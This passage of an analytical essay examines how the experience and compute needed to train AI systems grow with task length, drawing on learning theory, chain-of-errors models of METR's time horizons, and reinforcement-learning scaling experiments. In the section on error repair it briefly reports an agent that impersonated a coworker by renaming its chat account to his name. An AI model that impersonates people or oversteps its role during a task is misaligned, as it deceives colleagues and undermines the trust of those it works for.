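The proof constructs a finite set of policies, at least one of which is nearly optimal for the real environment. A list of numbers fully describes an environment by giving the reward for each action in each state and the probability of moving from there to each possible next state. Rounding these numbers to a grid fine enough to keep the errors small over T steps leaves finitely many possible environments, each with a best policy. The real environment is almost identical to one of those on the grid, so the best policy for that one is nearly the best for the real environment.

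The learner still has to find that policy, but it can use the same episodes to evaluate many policies at once. The number of episodes it needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For example, with ten states, two actions and T^(S·A) policies, a horizon of 1,000 gives 10⁶⁰ policies, the natural logarithm of which is only 138. A horizon of a million gives 10¹²⁰ policies, but the logarithm only doubles to 276. The logarithm of the number of policies accounts for one of the three factors of log T, and the other two come from the evaluation step.

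No computer could evaluate 10⁶⁰ policies one by one, so the 2020 result covers only data, not the learner's computation. Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on T entirely. Their learner collects data with stationary policies, which choose the same action in a given state at every time step. There are only A^S such policies, regardless of episode length. But their bound on the number of episodes is (S·A)^O(S)/ε⁵, which is exponential in the number of states.

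In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) found an algorithm with neither drawback. It runs in polynomial time and needs about S⁹A³/ε² episodes at any horizon, apart from logarithmic factors in the other quantities. With ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 8×10¹¹ episodes. An earlier efficient algorithm in their comparison does depend on log T, but its main terms come to only about 4,000 episodes. The newer bound would be better only if the logarithmic factors exceeded about 200 million. So it makes little practical difference whether the number of episodes is logarithmic in T or constant.

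### Episodes and steps

It matters much more that these theorems count episodes, because training compute depends on the number of steps a learner processes, and each episode lasts T steps. If T rises from 1,000 to a million, (log T)³ rises by a factor of 8, but each episode is also 1,000 times longer, so the bound on total steps rises by a factor of 8,000. Even with a constant number of episodes, it rises by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs at least on the order of T steps to find a near-optimal policy. If each step takes a fixed amount of computation, the most favorable theorem gives a compute requirement that is linear in T, as in Bio Anchors.

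That result also requires the environment to follow the same rules at every step. If the rules can differ between steps, the learner has T sets of rules to discover. Zhang and colleagues explain that its accumulated losses must then be larger by a factor of √T, which means the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to T. Since each episode has T steps, total experience grows as T².

The amount of data required also depends on how the reward is scaled. If the maximum total reward is always 1, a shortfall of 0.1 loses 10% of a task's value, whatever the task's length. But someone running a year-long project may care about a fixed loss, such as one day's work. If total value grows in proportion to T, a fixed loss is a share ε of that value that shrinks as 1/T. Since the number of episodes must grow at least as 1/ε², it then rises at least as T², and total experience at least as T³.

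The table converts these results into delays at tenfold annual growth, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The lock has two buttons.

| Task | Steps of experience | Added wait from T = 1 to T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed states and rules, total reward capped at 1 | T | 3 years |
| The same, but rules differ from step to step | T² | 6 years |
| Fixed states and rules, fixed absolute loss | T³ | 9 years |
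| Credit for each correct action (upper bound) | T³ | 9 years |
| Combination lock | T·2^T | 304 years |

### When the number of states grows with the task

The first three rows hold the number of states fixed, which is why they don't contradict the combination lock result. Suppose the 20-step lock has a display that shows how many presses have been correct so far, or "failed" after a mistake. It then has 22 states. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound under which a learner that explores systematically can master this lock in S·A·T steps, which is 880 steps or 44 attempts. Without the display, the learner's only information is which buttons it has pressed, so each sequence of presses is a separate state. There are about 2 million of these sequences, and their number grows exponentially with T, so a bound that is polynomial in S becomes exponential in T.

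In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of S·A/ε² episodes. If a project adds a fixed number of new situations every week, S grows in proportion to T, and total experience must grow at least as T². If the possible situations multiply at every step, the requirement can grow exponentially with T. This second case applies to text when a learner treats every passage as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passages.

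Neural networks apply what they learn from one passage to others like it, but theorists have shown that this doesn't guarantee that data requirements grow slowly with task length. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs*, considered tasks in which the value of each action under the best policy is a weighted sum of d features that the learner can observe. The learner only has to find the weights, but in the worst case the number of queries it needs is exponential in the smaller of d and the task length T. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) also proves lower bounds that are exponential in T for learners with good features. These theorems prove that some very hard tasks exist, but not that running a company or writing a large program is one of them.

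### How well language models fit the assumptions

Developers first train a language model to predict human text (pretraining) and later improve it with reinforcement learning. The closest theory to pretraining concerns imitation, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions without seeing any rewards. For a long time, the standard upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed grew as T², where T is the task length, when every step can earn a reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the number need not grow with T at all under two main conditions: the total reward has a fixed range, and the learner uses one set of parameters at every step. The result applies to learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which also use the same parameters at every position in a text.

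Each demonstration is still T steps long, so total data again grows linearly with T. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the expert's policy and that the set of policies it chooses from does not become too complex, though a harder task might require a larger set. Someone must also have recorded the demonstrations. People who finish a year-long project usually publish the result and not the thousands of decisions that led to it, so human text probably contains far fewer full demonstrations of long tasks than of short ones.

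Pretraining also changes the combination lock, because the learner no longer presses at random. If it chooses correctly with probability p at each of T steps, and its errors are independent, it needs (1/p)^T attempts on average for one success. At p = 0.99, the 1,000-step lock takes about 23,000 attempts instead of 10³⁰¹. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with T, but the base is so close to one that the growth may not matter over the lengths a forecaster cares about.

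A weaker starting point can still stop learning altogether. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for producing a particular target string. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a theorem consistent with this result. Within its framework, how well the pretrained model covers good answers sets a lower bound on every algorithm's running time.

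Developers can also give credit for partial progress, which removes the feature that makes the lock so hard. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding only the final answer with rewarding each intermediate result that a model reaches. It proves that with final-answer rewards the useful signal in an update shrinks exponentially as the number of intermediate results grows, and that partial credit avoids this. On synthetic math problems with a solution path of length 8, success rates were similar, at 68% with final-answer rewards and 65% with partial credit. At length 24, they were 9% and 19%, up from about 6% before training. However, the partial-credit method needs a worked solution for each training problem, which is hard to supply for a task that nobody has done.

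A curriculum, in which the model practices short tasks before long ones, does not need worked solutions. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified model that the number of attempts needed is exponential in T when training only on tasks of full length T, but polynomial with a curriculum. With the curriculum, each update needs a number of attempts proportional to T. If each of the T stages takes a similar number of updates, total experience grows roughly as T³. The proof assumes that the model keeps what it learned at earlier stages and that the next step does not become too hard to learn as the chain lengthens. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) has a similar theorem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

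Motwani and colleagues also tested this on a small language model, using chains of school math problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Training only on five-problem chains lowered accuracy on such chains from 3.6% to 1.5%, while a curriculum with equal compute raised it to 9.8%. These chains are easy to grade at every length, but for a year-long project, a developer would first have to find shorter tasks that can be graded on their own and teach the skills the whole project requires.

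## Models of long tasks as chains of steps

Learning theory concerns how much experience a learner needs before it can do a task at all. A simpler approach is to assume that a system can already do each part of a task and calculate how often it completes all of them without a mistake. This approach can produce linear, logarithmic or exponential requirements from a single formula.

Suppose a task has n steps, the system fails each one with probability e, and a single failure makes the whole task fail. If failures are independent, the system succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A 50% success rate then requires e to be about (ln 2)/n, which is 0.69% for a 100-step task and 0.069% for a 1,000-step task. How much more compute the longer task needs depends on how e falls as training compute C grows.

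| How step error falls with compute | Requirement for n steps | Extra compute, 100 to 1,000 steps | Added wait at tenfold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| e proportional to C^(−1) | linear in n | 10 times | 1 year |
| e proportional to C^(−0.5) | n² | 100 times | 2 years |
| e proportional to C^(−0.1) | n¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ times | 10 years |
| e proportional to 1/log C | exponential in n | 10²²⁵ times | 225 years |
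| e falls exponentially in C | logarithmic in n | 1.5 times | 2 months |

In general, if e falls as C^(−a), the requirement grows as n^(1/a). The row for 1/log C assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for the 100-step task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the same formula explains why progress on short tests can look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% seems a small gain, but it lengthens the task that a system completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

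Some direct evidence for a power law comes from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget if the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed. Log accuracy adds up along a chain, so if every step resembled one of these benchmark questions, the training requirement would be a power of n.

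The exponent is much less certain. If step error is proportional to the reducible loss, a is about 0.15, and a tenfold longer task requires about 3 million times as much compute. The trend in METR's time horizon suggests a larger exponent. The horizon doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, so if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a is about 0.5. Either step errors on METR's tasks have fallen much faster than the reducible loss, or the chain model leaves out something important, such as models' ability to correct their mistakes.

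### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain model to METR's results for AI agents. He replaced steps with the minutes a skilled person would need, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute if it hasn't already failed. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

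The model has one free parameter for each agent and makes precise predictions. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so if horizons double every seven months, an agent would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after it reached 50%.

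Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may do better because they repair their errors. Ord noted that the difference could also come from pooling people of different ability, because an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one.

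In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting new fits of a Weibull curve. In this curve, the success rate for a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is smaller. The fitted value of k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents had improved over the years almost entirely through increases in s, with little change in k.

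### Ududec's sum of surprisals

In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Cozmin Ududec (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute gave a more general version of the chain, in which steps need not be independent. Ududec split a task into n necessary steps and considered the probability of doing each one well enough, given that the earlier ones went well enough. The success rate is the product of these probabilities. It is also the exponential of minus the sum of the steps' surprisals, where a step's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. A step with a 99% chance of success adds about 0.01 to the sum.

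Under some further assumptions, the sum grows as a power of n, apart from noise, which gives the same shape as the Weibull curve. In any model of this form, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. This explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, which Ududec found puzzling.

He also wanted to explain patterns in the errors of METR's fit, where groups of AI models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. His fit removed the pattern across models, but a similar pattern across tasks remained, and he didn't know why. He left open what counts as a step in an agent's actual output, so the model doesn't yet give forecasters a way to count n for a new task.

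### Hilton's hardest step

A longer task has more steps and is more likely to contain a very hard one. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* approximates a task's difficulty by that of its hardest step. For each attempt, his model draws n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the AI model, all from the same distribution. The attempt succeeds if the largest number belongs to the AI model. Since each draw is equally likely to be the largest, the success rate is n_M/(n_M + n_T).

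If n_T is proportional to task length, the success rate plotted against the logarithm of length follows the S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits, with a slope of 1 in suitable units. Hilton calculated the slopes for 14 AI models in METR's data and found values from 0.71 to 1.13, most slightly below 1. Noisy estimates of task length would flatten the curves in this way. The slope for people was 0.56.

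The table compares the three curves for an agent that succeeds half the time at its horizon.

| Task length relative to 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Hardest step | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| One tenth | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| One quarter | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Twice | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |

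In Hilton's model, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many draws for the same success rate. He borrowed the idea from research on the board game Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, as if the number of draws were proportional to compute. If the same proportionality held for training on long tasks, the compute required would grow linearly with task length. But the number of draws could grow more slowly than compute, in which case the compute required would grow faster than linearly.

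Hilton considered both models incomplete, since an agent can recover from a small error and can also fail on a step that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face every step in turn, each with its own random difficulty. He called the constant hazard rate a null hypothesis and expected a better model to outperform it.

### What data could separate the models

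Success rates for very short or very long tasks would help distinguish the curves, which differ most there, but few such measurements exist. METR (2026) found that for recent AI models, reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and that the data don't favor either.

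More data of the same kind cannot determine whether the hazard changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that logistic curves with a slope of 1 or less, and Weibull curves with k of 1 or less, can arise even if every task has a constant hazard, provided that some tasks are riskier per minute than others. If these hazard rates are exponentially distributed, averaging across tasks gives exactly Hilton's curve.

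The training requirement depends on why the hazard appears to decline. Suppose error rates fall as C^(−0.5), where C is training compute. If the hazard declines during each task, with a Weibull shape parameter of k = 0.6, a tenfold longer task requires about 16 times as much compute. If the hazard is constant within each task and only varies between tasks, it requires 100 times as much. The same Weibull curve fits both cases at any one level of compute.

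Repeated runs of the same task give more evidence about whether tasks of similar length are equally risky. At the 50% horizon, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if they are, but 33% of the time if hazard rates vary as in the mixture that gives Hilton's curve. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a lot in difficulty. A record of where each run failed would test Hilton's idea more directly, since runs of the same task should keep failing at the same hard step.

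Another test is to give a system the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. Zhao did this with chains of simple calculations, each using the result of the one before. He ran the language model Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 chains, at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

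The error rate e therefore depended on n as well as on the model. If doubling a task's length doubled the error at every step, the compute requirement would grow as n^(2/a) instead of n^(1/a). At a = 0.5, a task ten times as long would need 10,000 times as much compute instead of 100 times. The tasks were artificial calculations, and the effect may be smaller in tasks where the opening instructions don't get longer. Zhao also reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard declines during a task. For some leading models it appeared to rise, but this interpretation depends on early steps being equally hard in short and long tasks.

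### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 timelines model is based on the Direct Approach, a derivation that applies similar reasoning to the length of text that can pass for human. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assumed that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.

The link to scaling laws is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of human text. It equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly, would gather against the model when reading human text. This evidence accumulates from token to token, much as risk accumulates from step to step in a chain. The number of tokens the judge needs to tell the model from a human is therefore inversely proportional to the reducible loss, and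 halving that loss doubles how long the model can pass for human, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* notes. For example, at a reducible loss of 0.1, an ideal judge would be 90% confident after about 20 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that a human judge is 53 times slower, and so would need about 1,000.

Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relation between compute and the length of text over which a model can pass for human as linear, but their graph has logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line on it is a power law. The length grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.15, which means that passing for human over a text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute. Epoch AI's range for the required length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, therefore spans about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the functional form of the scaling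 law was uncertain, but thought the required length might be an even larger source of uncertainty. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied the required length and the human slowdown factor in Epoch AI's interactive model and found the forecast dates fairly sensitive to both.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a system can be competent without resembling a person. A program can play Go very well in a style that is clearly not human, and training it to copy human players perfectly would be harder than training it to win. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers, or AI may transform the economy in some other way.

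Epoch AI calls the bound soft, so it lowers its estimates. It multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7, which turns a requirement of 10³² FLOP into 10³⁰. At tenfold growth a year, that makes the forecast date two years earlier. But the bound could also be too low, since a model might write a convincing paper without being able to do the months of experiments behind a real one.

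### Errors that lead to more errors

The basic chain assumes that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

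To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. With a fully correct history, the largest models they tested were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, including the larger ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

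Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, these results would imply error rates per step of about 0.01% for GPT-5 and 0.05% for Claude 4 Sonnet. At those rates, most tests of 1,000 separate steps would show no errors from either model.

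Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after an incorrect one. If each step depends only on the previous one, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. A forecaster who applied that rate to every step independently would expect half of all runs to contain a mistake within 14 steps, but it would actually take about 23. Clustering alone doesn't change the functional form if one error ruins the task, because only the chance of a first error matters.

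### What repair does to the formula

Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If they repair a share r of errors before lasting damage occurs, each step ruins the task with probability e(1 − r), and a 50% success rate requires e(1 − r) to be about 0.69/n. With r at 90%, an agent can make ten times as many errors, or complete tasks ten times as long, at the same success rate. If step error falls as C^(−0.5), the compute requirement is 100 times smaller at every task length, but its functional form stays the same.

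The form changes if repair also improves with training. If the unrepaired share, 1 − r, falls as C^(−b), the requirement grows as n^(1/(a+b)). With a at 0.15, the value suggested by the loss, and b at 0.35, the requirement grows as n², which would reconcile the loss with the growth of METR's time horizon. This value of b was chosen to produce that match rather than measured.

Measured repair rates are well below 90% for at least some agents. *ReflectPO* (2026) used an AI judge to check runs of Qwen3-8B on two sets of tool-use tasks. The judge found errors in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other, and the agent recovered from only 19% of the faulty steps. At that rate, repair lengthens the tasks the agent can complete by a factor of about 1.2.

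*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from a substantial share of errors in computer and web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Stronger models may recover more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's on the tasks they shared. The effect of such a gain on unrepaired errors depends on the starting rate. Going from 20% to 40.6% reduces them by about a quarter, whereas going from 70% to 90.6% reduces them by more than two thirds.

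If every mistake stayed repairable, success would hardly depend on task length. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off track, has a 30% chance of getting back at each step. It will be on track at the end of a long task about 97% of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. The training requirement would therefore level off as tasks got longer. But a small chance of permanent damage makes success decay exponentially with length again. If each step spent off track also has a 1% chance of ruining the task, the 50% horizon is about 2,150 steps, compared with 69 for an agent that can't repair any mistakes.

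Mistakes that nobody notices are the main obstacle to this kind of recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that in workflows of more than 60 steps, high-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate an overall repair rate.

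Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that needed information from a coworker named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Checking intermediate results can prevent an early mistake from spoiling later steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. If a developer could check every block of 24 steps, the agent could retry each failed block until it succeeded. If 87% of attempts succeeded, a 1,000-step task would take about 48 attempts. Longer tasks would need proportionally more attempts but no extra training.

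## Training experiments that vary the task's horizon or difficulty

The chain models assume some relation between training compute and step error. Researchers can also measure a training requirement directly by making a task longer or harder in controlled steps, training a system on each version, and recording how much experience it needs to reach the same standard. Bio Anchors multiplies the data requirement by the horizon, so the most useful experiment for judging it would vary only the horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind and discusses what it means for Cotra's forecast.

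### Performance measured in compute

Game scores are a poor measure for such experiments. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A graph of score against compute therefore has bumps caused by the scoring rules.

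Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which a model of any size in the same family reaches that score. Suppose the most efficient model size reaches 10 points after 10¹⁵ FLOP. Every agent that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, however much compute its own training took. On this scale, the results approximately followed a power law in model size and experience:

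I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants. The law has the same form as the one for text, with I^(−β) in place of the reducible loss, and it implies that the best model size grows as a power of the compute budget. But since intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute, a forecaster can't use the law to work out how much compute it would take to reach a score that no agent has reached.

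### A digit task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the agent sees a random digit, names it and earns a point if it is right. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, so a sensible algorithm would credit each point only to the answer that earned it. The researchers made the algorithm credit earlier answers too, with the credit multiplied by 1 − 2/(h+1) for each step back. They set h, the horizon, to values from 1 to 256. At h = 1 the multiplier is zero, so only the latest answer gets credit. At h = 256 it is 0.992, so most of the credit an answer gets comes from points earned by later answers.

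This makes the feedback noisier without changing the task. A learner improves by estimating from a batch of experience which way to adjust its parameters, and the researchers derived that the variance of this estimate is approximately

Σ + Π·(h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the part inherent in the task and Π the part that comes from crediting the wrong answers. Neither depends on h. The bracket is 0 at h = 1, about 14 at h = 16 and 254 at h = 256, so the variance is close to a constant plus a term proportional to h. A learner can offset a variance c times as large by using batches c times as large. The data needed for a given accuracy should therefore be an affine function of the horizon, meaning a constant plus a linear term: E = a + b·h.

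The experiments mostly agreed, with the number of interactions needed for 99% accuracy closely following an affine curve at each model size. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the requirement fell slightly as the horizon h rose, which suggested that a training setting was badly tuned.

The constant matters because Bio Anchors takes the data requirement of a short task and multiplies all of it by the horizon. Suppose the constant, a, is 100 times the coefficient on the horizon, b (an invented ratio). Raising the horizon from 1 to 1,000 then multiplies the data by 11 instead of 1,000. At tenfold annual growth, that adds about one year instead of three. Raising the horizon from 1,000 to a million multiplies the data by about 900, which adds almost three years. In this example, the constant therefore brings the date forward by at most two years. Pretraining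 might shrink the constant by teaching a model to recognize digits before it starts to earn rewards, and the linear term would then dominate at a shorter horizon.

Hilton and colleagues doubted that the constant is negligible for realistic tasks of different horizons. If it is large, a proportional rule fitted to short tasks overestimates the requirement for long ones. But their digit task also leaves out features that could make long tasks much harder. Its steps are independent, so the agent never has to explore to find a good state, and it gives a reward at every step. In the combination lock, by contrast, a learner may need millions of attempts to get its first reward. Cotra's effective horizon accounts for sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay. The digit-task results support a linear increase in the training requirement from delay alone, but they don't show how much the other factors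 add for a year-long project.

### Exponents and coefficients in games

A longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the relation between compute and the best model size, and left the exponent roughly the same. A model of a given size therefore needed more training. The exponent fell somewhat at long horizons, but the larger models had not trained long enough there to reach the efficient frontier, so the fitted exponents are probably too low.

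Difficulty had no clear effect on the exponents either. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on easy and hard modes of StarPilot and two other games, CoinRun and FruitBot, and the exponents usually differed less between two modes of one game than between two games. They suspected that people call a game easy when a near-perfect score takes little compute, even if the last few points take a lot. In CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as compute to the power of −0.40 in easy mode and −0.48 in hard mode. Hard mode started from a worse position, but cutting the ratio tenfold took about 120 times as much compute, compared with about 320 times in easy mode.

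The exponents varied more across different kinds of task. The best model size grew as compute to a power of about 0.40 to 0.65 in the three games, 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task and 0.76 in a one-on-one version of Dota 2. The most careful measurement for text gives about 0.5. Since compute is proportional to model size times data, an exponent of 0.4 means that data grows as model size to the power of 1.5, while an exponent of 0.8 means a power of 0.25. Cotra's power for data growth with model size is 0.8, which lies between these values and corresponds to a model-size exponent of 0.56. If the curves with powers of 0.25 and 1.5 agree at 10¹¹ parameters, they differ by more than four orders of magnitude in the data needed for her 3×10¹⁴ parameters.

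Hilton and colleagues warned against using their exponents this literally. They took snapshots at different points of the same training runs, but an accurate measurement can require a separately tuned run for each compute budget. Reinforcement learning results are also noisy, and the power law fitted only after they excluded an early period of training. They thought careful measurements might give an exponent of about 0.5 in every domain, but found their own data inconclusive.

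The differences between coefficients were too large for these problems to explain. Dota 2 and the digit task with h = 1 have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. At tenfold annual growth, that is a delay of 3.3 years. An earlier study of models that generate data found that small images took about 20 times as much training as text. The researchers suggested that Dota 2 has a longer horizon in a general sense that depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions an agent is currently learning. This lag may increase during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to ones with slower feedback. They noted that the horizon could then affect the exponents too.

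### Predicting larger runs with an Elo-type score

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether laws of this type hold for training runs much larger than those used to fit them. The researchers trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game with several dungeon levels. To get a smoother measure than game points, they adapted the Elo score, which chess organizations use to rate players. They ran each agent on the same 1,024 test levels and treated every level as a match between two agents, won by the one with more points. The Elo score summarizes how often an agent wins these matches, and it is set to zero for an agent that acts at random.

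The Elo score of the best agents rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. The researchers fitted these lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points in each game. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the researchers trained only the model size that their scaling law predicted would be best, and its Elo score was about 80 points below the forecast in both games. The shortfall could mean the line bends, but one model size at one budget is weak evidence. A straight line fitted to the raw game scores extrapolated much worse.

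Elo scores only compare agents with one another. A forecaster can extrapolate them to predict how often next year's agent will beat this year's, but cannot predict when an agent will be good enough for a particular job without knowing what score the job requires.

Zheng and colleagues also argued against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3×10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. They traced the reversal to a rule of the game. An agent must defeat eight enemies to unlock the door to each new level, but the door out of the first level is always open. Agents first learned to fight because it was easier than reaching the door, which stands in the middle of a mountain. Once they learned to reach the door, they stopped fighting. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model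 benefited from seeing more data for the same compute.

A forecaster who had only the runs around the reversal would have inferred the wrong trend. But the reversal covered only one order of magnitude, and the law for the best model size, which was fitted to larger runs, gave a value within 3% of the best size at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The example is good evidence that a trend can break when the reward changes what an agent is learning, but weaker evidence that no trend exists over longer ranges.

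### Tasks where a longer horizon changes the form

In the digit task, a longer horizon added noise without changing the underlying problem. Real tasks often become more complicated as they get longer. Jones (2021) studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. The compute needed for perfect play grew exponentially with board width, rising about sevenfold for each one-unit increase. Curves fitted to the smaller boards also predicted results on the larger ones well.

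Extending this curve from a 9×9 board to a 19×19 one would multiply the requirement by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, and add 8.5 years at tenfold annual growth. A power law in width that rose by the same total between 3×3 and 9×9 would add only about 3.4 years. Whether the curve is exponential also depends on how board size is measured. Jones's curve is exponential in width, but as a function of the number of cells (width squared), it rises faster than any power law and more slowly than an exponential.

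A 2026 theory called HORIZON makes the scaling exponents themselves depend on the horizon. It comes from *A Horizon-Dependent Intrinsic-Dimension Theory of Scaling for Biological Forecasting*, where the horizon h is how far ahead a model has to predict. Its law for the prediction error has the form of the scaling law for text, but the horizon sets both exponents:

L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where α = 4/d*(h) and β = 2/d*(h)

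N is again the number of parameters and D the amount of data. The new quantity, d*(h), is roughly the number of independent quantities a model must track to predict the state at horizon h. In a chaotic system, small differences grow over time, so details that hardly matter for the next moment become important for later ones. The theory adds up this growth:

d*(h) = d₀ + (1/log(1/ε))·∫₀ʰ Λ₊(τ) dτ

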